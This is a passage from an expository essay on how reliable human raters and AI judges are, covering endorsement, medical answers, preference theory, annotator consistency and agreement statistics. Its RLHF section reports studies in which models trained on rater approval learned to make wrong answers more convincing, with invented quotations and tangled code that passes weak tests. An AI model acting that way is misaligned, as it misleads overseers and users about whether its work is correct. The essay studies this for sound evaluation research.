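| Kappa: one trained rater and the other | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Kappa: each AI judge and the trained raters' average | 0.67–0.72 | 0.65–0.71 | 0.63–0.65 |
| Kappa: lay average and the trained raters' average | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| Present according to both trained raters, and lay majority agrees (sensitivity) | 86% | 67% | 60% |
| Absent according to both trained raters, and lay majority agrees (specificity) | 59% | 80% | 86% |

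The lay majority caught 18 of the 30 instances of endorsement that both trained raters had marked, and missed the other 12 even though the form asked them to look for endorsement. With so few cases, the true detection rate could plausibly lie anywhere from 42% to 75%. Specificity was 86%, so lay raters seldom saw endorsement where the trained raters saw none.

Lay raters also found the personas about equally helpful, scoring the default 2.73, the friend 2.87 and the therapist 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4. They could tell the personas apart somewhat, guessing correctly 48% of the time, against 33% by chance. A developer who validated an AI judge against these helpfulness ratings would have no reason to choose one that detects endorsement.

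The trained raters are a shaky reference on endorsement, though, with a kappa of only 0.40 between them. Counting only the cases they both marked helps, but leaves a small sample. Chi and colleagues also warn against concluding that the AI judges outperformed the trained raters. The judges' kappas are higher on Endorse partly because an average of two people is less noisy than one person. Comparing the judges with the lay average is fairer, because both face the same reference, and there the judges are clearly ahead. (Even so, the judges had the trained raters' full form and the lay raters didn't.)

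Endorsement isn't always a fault, because someone who has been badly treated may need to hear that they were. The researchers also didn't measure how the answers affected people. We can conclude that lay raters miss a behaviour a developer may want to control, but not that their helpfulness ratings were mistaken.

### Medical answers

In medicine, an error is usually easier to define. For *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues had four physicians assess GPT-3's answers to patients' questions, and sorted the answers into high and low accuracy. They then showed these answers, mixed with doctors' replies from a health website, to about 100 lay people who didn't know the sources. The lay raters judged 95% of the high-accuracy answers valid, 87% of the low-accuracy answers and 81% of the doctors' replies. All three types of answer averaged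 between 40 and 47 words, so length doesn't explain these ratings.

The physicians' labels behind this apparent failure of lay judgment are open to question. The physicians knew that an AI had written the answers. Six other physicians, who rated the AI's and doctors' answers without knowing the sources, found no significant difference in accuracy. The threshold was also strict, since an answer with three verdicts of "maybe" and one of "yes" went into the low-accuracy group. Some of the answers that lay raters supposedly misjudged may have been reasonable but marked down by sceptical physicians.

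Lay raters don't trust advice blindly, but some would still approve wrong advice. In *But it sounded confident*, 115 participants judged medical advice from a chatbot, some of it deliberately wrong. Between 62% and 87% agreed that the accurate advice was accurate. For one piece of wrong advice about chest pain, 27% thought it was accurate, 42% disagreed and the rest were neutral.

Whether a rater needs expertise also depends on how much the answers differ in quality. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* compared a beginner, an advanced and an expert evaluator on 70 medication questions, each with one answer from a physician and one from a chatbot. All three preferred the physician's answer at least 97% of the time, but the beginner found factual errors in 46% of the chatbot's answers, the advanced evaluator in 33% and the expert in 56%. A less expert rater can pick the better answer when the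 gap is large. If the answers are close, the choice may depend on a single error, and these evaluators would often have disagreed about whether the error was there.

Raters who lack expertise can also be too harsh. In *When AI speaks like a specialist*, specialists in inflammatory bowel disease rated a set of answers 4.32 out of 5 on average, while other clinicians rated them 3.95. The non-specialists may have marked down sound advice because they didn't recognize it.

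### Training on the approval of raters who can't check

If raters can't check an answer, a model trained on their approval may learn to make wrong answers more convincing. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known test of this. Its models were small and are long out of date, and later criticism has weakened the result, but people still cite it as evidence that training on human approval is unsafe.

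The researchers used two tasks with known correct answers. In QuALITY, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In APPS, it wrote a program to solve a coding problem. They trained models with RLHF, then asked people to judge answers from before and after training. For QuALITY, 35 freelancers, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes per answer. For APPS, ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests.

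| | QuALITY, reward model trained on this task | QuALITY, general reward model | APPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers that people approved, before and after RLHF | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| All verdicts that were mistaken, before and after RLHF | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The share of wrong answers that people approved (the false positive rate) rose by 24.1 percentage points on QuALITY with the task-specific reward model and by 18.3 points on APPS. The models had barely improved at either task. If each evaluator independently had a 65% chance of approving any wrong QuALITY answer, a majority of eleven evaluators would approve 85% of the wrong answers.

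The evaluators' comments help explain why. Before training, the QuALITY model often contradicted itself or cited irrelevant evidence when it was wrong. Afterwards its arguments were more consistent, and its invented quotations and statistics were more believable. The trained coding model wrote tangled programs that were hard to read, so the students relied on testing them, and wrong programs could pass all three to five tests that a student wrote. (During training, the researchers had rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests, to imitate how people check code.)

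In their 2026 critique, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the original code and found that the QuALITY model received only the beginning of each story during training. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86–88% of the shortened stories didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model received none of the story, so it had no way to reward the model for being right. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the main thing left for it to learn was persuasion.

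Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full story, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and let it reason before answering. RLHF then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and reward no longer rose while accuracy fell. When they shortened the stories again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, but that pattern didn't return. The missing text therefore explains why the model didn't learn to answer correctly, but may not fully explain why it became more misleading.

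The critique by Chandna and colleagues has gaps too. They didn't repeat the human study, and they reran only the version with the general reward model, whereas the 24.1-point figure comes from the other version. They found that about a third of the coding problems were also cut short, but didn't retrain the coding model. Wen's team told them that the limited information was deliberate, since real raters can't check everything either. That fairly describes a lay rater judging expert content, but it narrows the claim to cases where the grader can't see whether an answer is right. Where the grader can see this, even imperfectly, a model may gain more from giving correct answers than from making wrong ones convincing. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but dispute how strongly it shows up in ordinary RLHF.

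Later work supports a weaker version of the original finding. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%. On a benchmark set in a marketplace, it also made empty rhetoric, unverified claims and other misleading language more common. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's explanation helps a rater notice that its answer is wrong. The test used wrong answers to school maths problems that had fooled a rater who saw no explanation. Raters caught 72% of these errors when the explanations came from a model fine-tuned on examples, and 60% when they came from the same model after further training on preferences.

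The raters in that comparison were AI models. Zhu and colleagues also tested 19 students on harder problems. The explanations didn't help the students, who judged 84% of answers correctly without an explanation and 81% with one.

### Time and pay

Many of these errors may come from rushed or badly paid work rather than missing knowledge. This objection is strong for QuALITY, whose passages average about 5,000 tokens. Reading one would take roughly a quarter of an hour, but the evaluators had three minutes. The correct answers came from groups of three to five people with no time limit, so the task didn't need specialist knowledge, and ordinary careful readers with enough time could have served as the reference.

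Low pay is a weaker explanation. Wen and colleagues paid QuALITY evaluators $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one, and the coding students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the earlier ones. Chi and colleagues paid at or above the recruitment platform's recommended rates. A 45-word medical answer also takes little time to read, although looking up the facts would take longer.

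None of these experiments varied time or pay while keeping the raters and answers the same, so we don't know how much of the gap a developer could close by spending more. More time should help most when raters have the evidence in front of them or can easily find it, and least when understanding it takes years of training.

### When experts disagree

Replacing lay raters with experts doesn't guarantee a reliable reference standard. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) warns that even specialists may judge citations lazily and recommends giving them explicit criteria and tools for checking sources.

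In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists agreed poorly when rating AI answers, even with explicit criteria. They rated 360 answers to invented mental health messages on eight five-point scales, after practising with the scales together for 90 minutes. The researchers measured reliability with the *intraclass correlation*, roughly the share of variation in the scores that comes from real differences between answers. It ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, where anything below 0.40 counts as poor. Answers about suicide and self-harm were among those the psychiatrists disagreed on most.

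These figures somewhat overstate the disagreement. The scores typically differed from their average by about half a point. If most answers are of similar quality, even small disagreements account for much of the variation.

But the psychiatrists disagreed systematically. On a scale for how clearly an answer set out the AI's limits, one psychiatrist gave 170 answers a 4, and another gave 163 of those a 2. In interviews, the stricter psychiatrist said that an answer earned a high score only if it explicitly reminded the user that they were talking to an AI, not a professional. The more lenient one was satisfied if the answer didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Averaging their scores gives a 3, which reflects neither standard, and with a larger panel the average would depend on how many psychiatrists with each standard the researchers happened to recruit.

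The two psychiatrists disagreed about whether an answer needed the reminder, though they could easily have agreed on whether it contained one. More medical knowledge wouldn't settle their disagreement, but it would settle whether two drugs interact. On questions like that, an expert's judgment is still better evidence than a lay rater's, even though experts are sometimes wrong.

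## By what standard can a rater's preference be wrong?

Before we call a rater's choice an error, we need to know what would have made it correct. Two psychiatrists may both know all the relevant facts and still disagree about whether an answer must remind users that they are talking to an AI. It isn't obvious that either of them is mistaken, or what they would be mistaken about. The same doubt applies to raters' taste for flattery, confidence and length.

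We can treat a rater's preference as evidence of something else, such as whether an answer is true, useful, or in the interests of the person who asked. The rater can then be wrong, because evidence can mislead. Alternatively, we can treat the preference as settling which answer is better, because what is good for a person depends on what that person wants. Anyone who overrules the rater then needs the authority to do so, and being better informed doesn't provide it.

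### Evidence or authority

In the example about the president of South Africa, a rater who preferred the answer "Jacob Zuma" would be wrong even if every other rater agreed. Now suppose someone asks for a birthday verse for their sister, receives one that rhymes and one that doesn't, and prefers the one that rhymes. A poet may find the other better written, and an AI judge may correctly predict that most people would choose it, but neither fact shows that this person chose wrongly.

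In *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009), the philosopher David Sobel discusses an analogy by David Enoch. If you want to know the time, it makes sense to clean your watch and charge its battery, because the watch can be wrong. But if the time were whatever your watch showed, there would be nothing to repair. Similarly, it makes sense for a developer to correct votes for response length, or to give some raters more weight than others, only if the votes are supposed to track something.

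A person's authority also covers only what is good for that person, so it matters who is judging. In an arena, the voter normally wrote the prompt, so the vote may settle which answer suited them. A paid rater comparing birthday verses for a stranger's sister can only guess what the stranger would like, and the guess can be wrong. Users can't settle questions about other people either. If someone enjoys an answer explaining how to harass a neighbour, that doesn't show that a model should give it.

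Many prompts combine factual requirements with matters of taste. If a user asks for a funny film under two hours long and likes an answer that recommends a three-hour film, an AI judge can be right to reject that answer because of the film's length. It has much less basis for rejecting the answer because critics found the film unfunny.

### Informed preferences

In *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, the economist John Harsanyi defends a principle he calls preference autonomy, which holds that in deciding what is good for someone, "the ultimate criterion can only be his own wants and his own preferences". He leaves room for mistakes by distinguishing *manifest* preferences from *true* ones. Manifest preferences show in behaviour and may rest on false beliefs, careless reasoning or strong emotion. True preferences are those the person would have with all the relevant facts, the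 greatest possible care in reasoning, and a state of mind suited to rational choice.

His later paper *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* gives the example of Ron, who has pneumonia and wants drug B, although only drug A would work. Ron's informed preference is for A, because he would choose it if he knew the medical facts. If one chatbot recommended A and another B, Ron might rate the second answer higher, and he would be wrong by his own standard. Harsanyi also mentions Freud, who refused strong painkillers in his last illness because he would rather think in torment than be unable to think clearly. If Freud understood what the drugs did, a doctor who knew more medicine still couldn't show that he had chosen wrongly.

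The philosophers Richard Brandt and Peter Railton defended similar views. Railton asks what a fully informed version of you would want the actual you to want, rather than what that version would want for itself, because the two have different needs. In an example from a LessWrong forum post co-written by crazy88, a person who wants to see a film should look up when it starts, but a fully informed person already knows and has no wish to look it up. Rosati (1995) calls such theories "Ideal Advisor" accounts.

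Enoch meant his watch analogy as an objection to these theories. If a person's wants determine what is good for them, he argues, it is hard to explain why we should correct those wants before counting them, unless we already think there is a right answer for them to match. Sobel replies with the example of an ice cream tasting. To find out which flavour you like best, a careful tester has you cleanse your palate between samples and varies the order. These steps give you a more accurate idea of the options, but the result still depends on which you like.

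Developers can respect a user's authority and still improve the conditions under which the user chooses. They can hide which company made each answer, vary the order and show the results of a fact-check. If the user still prefers the longer answer, the preference stands. To then adjust the score for length, developers would have to argue that the vote was evidence of something besides what the user likes. Users who rate flattering answers may also lack relevant information. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants often thought a model instructed to side with them was objective, so we can't tell from their ratings what they would have preferred had they known about the instruction.

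Sobel is also the best-known critic of the idea that *full* information could supply this standard. He raised four objections to it in an earlier paper, *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994). He argues that an adviser may have to know what two lives are like from the inside to compare them fairly, and that living one life can leave a person unable to experience another without bias. Suppose the adviser lives each life in turn, forgets it before starting the next, and recovers all the memories at the end. As crazy88 and the post's co-author summarize his objections, the adviser may then be unable to appreciate a life as it seemed to the person living it, and the process might drive the adviser mad. Advisers idealized at different times in a person's life may also disagree with each other, and an adviser used to near-perfection might conclude that the ordinary person would be better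 off dead.

These objections give little reason not to tell Ron which drug works. They are a problem for a theory that defines a person's good as whatever a perfect adviser would recommend, because a definition has to work in every case. A developer only needs a method that produces better ratings than uninformed raters give. But the objections do matter for prompts about whether to leave a marriage or a religious order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Well-Being* describes a monk who has lived in a monastery since childhood and is offered work outside as a cook or gardener. He chooses to stay, but he has no idea what the other lives would be like, and a list of facts about gardening may not be enough to give him that understanding.

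Informed preferences are also hard to use as a standard because, as Harsanyi acknowledges, we can only infer them. Someone has to decide which facts Ron was missing and what he would have chosen if he had known them. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* criticizes economists who try to recover people's true preferences by removing the effects of psychological errors. These economists assume that inside each fallible person there is a rational agent whose preferences will appear once the errors are gone. If no such agent exists, the person who removes the errors may be supplying the preferences rather than recovering them.

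### The case against preferences as a target

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that AI systems shouldn't aim at satisfying preferences at all, even a single person's. Part of their argument concerns how researchers infer what people want from what they choose. The usual model is *Boltzmann rationality*, under which people mostly choose what they value more but sometimes slip. For two answers with values $U(y_1)$ and $U(y_2)$ to the rater, it gives

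$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma\big(\rho\,[U(y_1) - U(y_2)]\big)$$

where $\rho$ measures how reliably the rater picks the better one. At $\rho = 0$ the choice is a coin flip, and as $\rho$ grows the rater almost always picks the answer they value more. This is the Bradley–Terry model from RLHF, with the reward $r$ standing for $\rho U$.

The model allows for random slips but not for consistent mistakes. If raters slightly favour a flattering answer, the reward model gives it a slightly higher score, whether the raters enjoyed the flattery or mistook it for a fair assessment. More data of the same kind won't separate the two explanations. In the extreme case, reversing the signs of both $\rho$ and $U$ leaves every predicted probability unchanged, so a rater who wants good answers and usually picks them produces the same data as one who wants bad answers and usually fails to pick them. We reject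 the second kind of rater because of what we know about people, not because of the choices. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite work by Armstrong and Mindermann showing that even a general preference for simpler explanations doesn't rule out such cases. Preference data alone therefore can't establish whether raters are right or wrong.

Their other objections would apply even if researchers could infer preferences perfectly. People build preferences from reasons and values, so a score for how much someone likes an answer leaves out why they like it. Some values have no common scale. A person may be unable to say how much honesty they would give up for a given amount of kindness, yet combining the two into a single reward number requires a definite trade-off. Preferences also change over time and across situations. And developers often ask people to judge something specific, such as how harmful an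 answer is, then treat the result as an overall preference.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose instead that the people affected by an AI system negotiate and agree on standards that fit its social role. For a general-purpose assistant, the standard is what a good assistant would do. This explains why an assistant should correct Ron about his medicine but give the sister her rhyming verse, as a good human assistant would. An AI judge can also apply this standard instead of predicting what raters will like.

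Under this proposal, people still have to agree on what a good assistant does, and someone has to judge whether a particular answer meets that standard. The psychiatrists broadly agreed on the assistant's role but interpreted one requirement in opposite ways. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say they are offering a research agenda rather than a decisive argument for any one claim. Their objections are strongest against treating a choice alone as a complete statement of what someone values, and weaker against using it as one piece of evidence.

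### Do raters have a preference at all?

Both readings of a preference judgment assume that the rater has a preference. Ghafouri and colleagues question that assumption, drawing on sixty years of research into surveys. People often answer questions on which they have no opinion, and give a different answer when a researcher asks again months later. Ghafouri and colleagues sort raters' responses into four types:

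| Type of response | What it means | Example: one annotator's scores out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The annotator has no view but answers anyway | "Hi there! How can I help you today?" in reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | The annotator forms a view on the spot from whatever seems relevant | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 |
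| Measurement artifact | The annotator misread or misunderstood the task | A reply that only repeated the user's message: 47 and 1 |
| Genuine preference | The annotator has a real view, perhaps not a settled one | Agreement that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person: 63 and 85 |

To tell these apart, they propose asking the same person equivalent questions and checking whether the answers match. For annotator $a$ and a set $X$ of repeated items, consistency is

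$$C_a = \frac{1}{|X|} \sum_{x \in X} \mathbb{1}\big[\,|r_a(x,c_1) - r_a(x,c_2)| \le \tau\,\big]$$

Here $r_a$ is the annotator's score, $c_1$ and $c_2$ are two conditions that shouldn't affect it, and $\tau$ is the largest difference we are willing to ignore, such as 15 points out of 100. The conditions can be two different days, two wordings of the same request, or two orders of presentation. Scores that change from day to day suggest a non-attitude, scores that change with the wording suggest a constructed preference, and scores that change with the order suggest carelessness. A fourth test checks whether an annotator's answers to different questions about the same value are consistent.

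Ghafouri and colleagues applied the tests for time and wording to two existing datasets. In PRISM, where people score chatbot replies, 136 of 683 near-identical pairs got scores from the same person that differed by at least 15 points. In 44 of those cases, the prompt, reply and model were the same. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. They examined only cases where the scores had already disagreed, so these aren't shares of all ratings.

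In PluriHarms, where people score how harmful a prompt is, three pairs of prompts made the same request in different words. An annotator's two scores for a pair were within 15 points of each other in 71% of cases and more than 30 points apart in 17%. One annotator gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a rewording of it.

The finding that removing inconsistent annotators flipped 18.6% of majority verdicts on harm comes from a different measure. The researchers grouped the PluriHarms prompts by theme and compared how much each annotator's scores varied within a theme with how much a random selection of that annotator's scores varied. They then simulated panels of five annotators, counting a score above 50 as a vote for "harmful". Compared with panels drawn from everyone, panels drawn only from the more consistent half gave a different majority verdict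 on 17 prompts, and panels from the less consistent half did so on 11. Some of the flips may therefore come from changing who sits on the panel rather than from removing unreliable people.

Variation in an annotator's scores within a theme is also a doubtful sign of inconsistency. Suppose two prompts concern drugs, one mildly worrying and the other dangerous. An annotator who scores them 10 and 90 has distinguished between them, and one who scores both 90 has not. Yet the second counts as more consistent. The second also gives a higher average harm score, so the measure may partly create the pattern that Ghafouri and colleagues report, in which consistent annotators judge prompts more harshly. The 13-point difference they report is between the more and less consistent halves, so removing the less consistent half would move the overall average by only about half as much. Ghafouri and colleagues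 leave open whether filtering annotators this way produces a better reward model.

The repeated scores are stronger evidence, because "Hello" was identical when it scored 10 and when it scored 100. But both datasets use scores out of 100, and people may find it harder to reproduce a number than a choice between two answers. Ghafouri and colleagues concede that many RLHF comparisons, especially those between a clearly better and a clearly worse answer, probably reflect stable preferences. They are mainly concerned with judgments about harm, political neutrality, emotional support and controversial advice. They also accept that a person who chooses one answer in 75% of contexts may have a weak but real preference worth training on.

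Passing the consistency tests doesn't make a preference correct. A rater who always prefers flattery will be consistent, and so will one who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" when the developer meant "emotionally supportive". Ghafouri and colleagues note that consistency tests can't detect this kind of misunderstanding. But the tests can show that some responses deserve little weight on either reading, because they are poor evidence and don't reflect a settled wish that could be respected.

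### The regress of reference standards

To show that raters are wrong, researchers need something else to compare them with, and we can then ask why we should trust that.

| What raters got wrong | What researchers compared them with | Where that reference came from |
|---|---|---|
| Missed factual errors (Hosking and colleagues) | The researchers' own checks | People checking more carefully |
| Approved wrong answers about a long passage (Wen and colleagues) | Answers from groups of three to five readers | People with no time limit |
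| Approved faulty programs (Wen and colleagues) | Known correct results | Tests that people wrote and a computer ran |
| Accepted inaccurate medical answers (Shekar and colleagues) | Four physicians' verdicts | Medical training and research |
| Missed endorsement of a one-sided story (Chi and colleagues) | Two trained raters' scores | A form that defined endorsement |
| Scored equivalent prompts differently (Ghafouri and colleagues) | The same annotators' other scores | The researchers' view of which prompts are equivalent |

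Every row involves human judgment. This is especially clear in Ghafouri and colleagues' work, where they decided for themselves whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about a greeting. They acknowledge that other researchers might classify borderline cases differently. They also used three AI models to group the PluriHarms prompts by theme and kept only the labels on which all three agreed, so AI feedback helped decide which human annotators looked unreliable.

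This doesn't make all the references equally doubtful. A person may write a poor test for a program, but believing that a faulty program works won't make it pass. Physicians can be wrong about a drug, and a clinical trial can show that they are. In both cases the chain of references leads to a result that can contradict what everyone involved believes. Giving readers more time works for a similar reason. Anyone can check the passage, and a hurried reader who sees the relevant sentence will usually accept the correction.

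On matters of taste, the final standard is the judgment of the person whose taste it is. A standard is harder to find for harm, tact and emotional support. We can measure some consequences of an answer, such as whether people apologize after reading it, but not whether an apology was called for. Training raters and giving them definitions may make them agree more, though the agreement could reflect the definitions. Even with a detailed form, the two trained raters in the study by Chi and colleagues agreed only moderately about endorsement. When people still disagree after seeing the same evidence, choosing a reference standard means deciding whose judgment to follow, and calling the other side mistaken hides that decision.

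In most of these studies, people with more time, training or information corrected other people, so "humans against AI" misdescribes the dispute about raters. An AI judge that disagrees with crowdworkers but agrees with physicians has matched one human judgment instead of another. If it also disagrees with the physicians, it may still be right, but its developers would need to show this with a clinical trial, a working program or an argument that people can check. On a question of taste, they would need the consent of the person they are overruling.

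## What does agreement with fallible raters prove about an AI judge?

When raters are the gold standard, a disagreement counts against the AI judge even if the raters are wrong. If each comparison has a right answer, we can calculate how much this can distort the result.

### Agreement and accuracy

Take comparisons between one right and one wrong answer. Let the raters' verdict be right with probability $h$. Let the judge be right with probability $a$ when the raters are right, and with probability $b$ when they are wrong. The judge's accuracy is

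$$\text{accuracy} = ha + (1-h)\,b$$

The judge agrees with the raters when both are right. It also agrees when both are wrong, because there is only one wrong answer to pick:

$$\text{agreement} = ha + (1-h)(1-b)$$

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

$$\text{accuracy} - \text{agreement} = (1-h)(2b-1)$$

Since $b$ lies between 0 and 1, the last bracket lies between −1 and 1. The agreement rate therefore fixes the judge's accuracy only to within the raters' own error rate, $1-h$, in either direction. If raters are wrong 2% of the time, that hardly matters. If they are wrong 25% of the time, it matters a lot, as three hypothetical judges show for $h = 0.75$:

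| | Right when raters are right ($a$) | Right when raters are wrong ($b$) | Accuracy | Agreement with raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 90% | 90% | 90% | 70% |
| Judge B | 95% | 20% | 76% | 91% |
| Judge C | 75% | 45% | 67.5% | 70% |

A developer who chooses the judge that agrees most with the raters picks Judge B, which repeats four in five of the raters' mistakes and is barely more accurate than they are. Agreement also doesn't distinguish Judge A, which corrects most of those mistakes, from Judge C, which is less accurate than the raters. If each position holds the right answer equally often, kappa doesn't distinguish A from C either, since both have a kappa of 0.40.

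Judge B's high agreement is evidence against it. A perfect judge would agree with these raters 75% of the time, so any agreement above 75% must come from shared mistakes. At 91% agreement, the judge must be wrong on at least 16% of the items. But a developer can conclude this only if they know $h$, which they can't learn from the agreement rate.

Agreement ranks two judges correctly if they are equally accurate on the items that raters get wrong. The difference in accuracy between two judges is the difference in their agreement plus $2(1-h)(b_1-b_2)$, where $h$ is the raters' accuracy and $b_i$ is judge $i$'s accuracy on the items raters get wrong. The last term is zero when $b_1 = b_2$. Assuming this equality may be fair for two versions of the same judge, but it is a poor assumption if one judge learned to imitate raters and the other checks facts.

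We could also assume that the judge's mistakes have nothing to do with the raters' mistakes, so that $a = b$. Accuracy then follows from agreement:

$$a = \frac{\text{agreement} - (1-h)}{2h-1}$$

For 70% agreement, this gives 90%, which is correct for Judge A but 22.5 points too high for Judge C. The assumption is doubtful for language models because many were trained on human preferences and may favor confident or flattering answers, as the raters do. Measuring $b$ directly requires establishing the right answers to some of the items by a better method than asking the same raters.

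On pure matters of taste, the user's own choice settles which answer is better, so $h = 1$ by definition and agreement with the user is the same as accuracy.

### As good as a second rater

Researchers often compare a judge's agreement with people to the agreement between two people, because no agreement rate is high or low in itself. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable behaviour in AI models, the judge agreed with human annotators on 86.7% of verdicts, and the annotators agreed with each other on 88.9%. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a study of how models respond when users disagree with them, the judge had to classify what happened to the model's original claim into one of four categories. The judge's kappa with an expert was 0.52, and the kappa between two experts was 0.54. The researchers take this as a sign that the distinction is hard for anyone.

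Another figure from the same study fits that explanation poorly. On the items where both experts chose the same category, which should have been the easier ones, the judge matched them only 44.9% of the time. With the four categories merged into two, for claims the model kept or dropped, it matched them 85.2% of the time. The kappas come from samples of different sizes, 320 and 100 responses, which may explain some of the mismatch. Still, the two kappas can be similar even when the judge fails on items that people find clear.

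Matching human–human agreement also doesn't show that a judge is as accurate as a person. Suppose two raters are each right 75% of the time and make their mistakes independently. They agree on $0.75^2 + 0.25^2 = 62.5\%$ of the comparisons. Judge C's 70% agreement is higher than that, even though Judge C is less accurate than either rater. If the raters instead share many of their mistakes, perhaps because both trust confident writing, they might agree on 85%. Judge B still passes, but Judge A, the most accurate of the three, fails. The more mistakes the raters have in common, the more this comparison favours a judge that makes them too.

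*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) makes a related argument using measurement theory. An AI judge's agreement with people is evidence of *convergent validity*, meaning that two measures of the same thing give similar results. This agreement supports the judge only if the human judgments are themselves valid.

### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turn the comparison with a second rater into a statistical test. It needs at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 items. The researcher leaves out one annotator and checks, for each item, whether the judge or that annotator is closer to the others. When the task is to choose a label, closeness is the share of the others who chose the same label.

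Let $\rho^f_j$ be the share of items on which the judge does at least as well as annotator $j$, and $\rho^h_j$ the share on which annotator $j$ does at least as well as the judge. A tie counts towards both. The judge beats annotator $j$ if the data show, with statistical significance, that

$$\rho^f_j > \rho^h_j - \varepsilon$$

The researcher repeats this for every annotator and corrects for multiple tests. The judge passes if it beats at least half of the annotators.

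$\varepsilon$ is an allowance for the judge being cheaper than a person. Calderon and colleagues recommend 0.2 when the annotators are experts, 0.15 when they are skilled workers and 0.1 when they are crowdworkers. A judge can therefore pass even if the annotators did somewhat better. Many of the results depend on the allowance. When the researchers varied it for four models on ten datasets, every model failed on nine of the ten with $\varepsilon$ below 0.05, and nearly every model passed on nine of the ten with $\varepsilon$ above 0.3.

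On eight of the ten datasets, at least one of the six models passed the test at the recommended settings, though all six models are long out of date. None passed on MT-Bench, where Zheng and colleagues had found that GPT-4 agreed with people as often as people agreed with each other. The failures on MT-Bench are weak evidence against that finding, because the sample had only about two annotators per item and judges rarely pass the test when there is little data.

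The test is more careful than simply comparing two percentages, but it still measures closeness to the annotators. Calderon and colleagues assume that nobody has the correct answers and use the annotators' collective view instead. They prove that, for tasks with labels, the best possible judge under their test always predicts the annotators' majority vote, so it is exactly as accurate as the majority. If three annotators all make the same mistake on an item, a judge that avoids the mistake loses to each of them on that item.

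For this reason they recommend experts as annotators. For researchers who can get only one expert, they describe a variant that compares how well the judge and several non-experts match that expert's answers. This gives the judge credit for correcting the non-experts, as long as the expert is right. They point out that the variant is also easy to abuse, since a researcher can make the judge look good by recruiting weak non-experts.

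### When mistakes are rare

Even when human raters are the proper authority, a judge can agree with them almost all the time and still fail at its job. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (Tang and Qu, 2026) gives an example from linguistics. A *minimal pair* is two sentences that differ in one grammatical respect, only one of which is supposed to sound acceptable. Researchers use such pairs to test whether a language model gives the acceptable sentence a higher probability. Native speakers check the pairs first, because they sometimes disagree with the writer about which sentences sound acceptable.

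Tang and Qu tested whether AI judges could do this checking. They used 348 pairs of English sentences, each already judged by about 20 crowdworkers. In 19 "problem pairs", at most half of the crowdworkers had chosen the sentence that was supposed to be acceptable. Tang and Qu shuffled the crowdworkers 1,000 times, each time forming panels of one, three and five and using the majority vote of the others as the reference. Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna judged the same pairs in two ways.

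| Who checked the pairs | Agreement with the held-out majority | Problem pairs found |
|---|---|---|
| One rater | 86.9% | 47% |
| Five raters | 93.4% | 44% |
| AI judges, choosing the better sentence | 93.7–95.3% | 9–20% |
| AI judges, rating each sentence separately | 81.2–90.1% | 38–52% |

An AI judge that chooses between the sentences has a higher agreement rate than a panel of five people, but when most of the labels are right, a judge can get a high rate by rarely objecting. Only 19 of the 348 pairs are problem pairs, so a checker that approved every pair without reading it would agree with the majority about 95% of the time and find none of the 19.

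But the 47% for one rater overstates how well people did. A coin toss would find half of the problem pairs, and the held-out majority accepted about five in six of the pairs that a single rater flagged. A fairer measure is the *F1 score*, which combines the share of problem pairs found with the share of flags that were correct. One rater scored 0.24, five raters 0.37, and the AI judges choosing between sentences 0.15 to 0.22. These differences are uncertain because there were so few problem pairs. In the preregistered comparison, the best AI judge did worse than three raters, but the margin of error included zero.

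On a larger set of 1,693 Quebec French pairs, the AI judges choosing between sentences found 38–46% of the problem pairs, and a single rater found 50%. By F1 score, these judges did slightly better than one rater and worse than three. So the very low detection rates may be limited to the English set, but the agreement rate would be a poor guide to detection in either language.

The AI judges also tended to wrongly flag pairs that language models get wrong. Tang and Qu gave the pairs to ten open language models. Among pairs that people accepted, the models scored 18.9 points lower on those that the main AI judge had flagged than on the rest. The models also did worse on pairs that a single rater flagged, but the gap was smaller. Deleting everything the AI judge flagged raised the models' average score by 5.6 points, whereas deleting the same number of pairs at random left it unchanged. In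 one French pair, 11 of 12 native speakers preferred the word *copinages* to the English loanword *plugs*, while most of the AI judges and most of the models being tested preferred *plugs*. Tang and Qu therefore recommend having people review flagged pairs instead of deleting them, and reporting how many of the pairs that people reject are also flagged by the judge.

### The same judges on votes and on correctness

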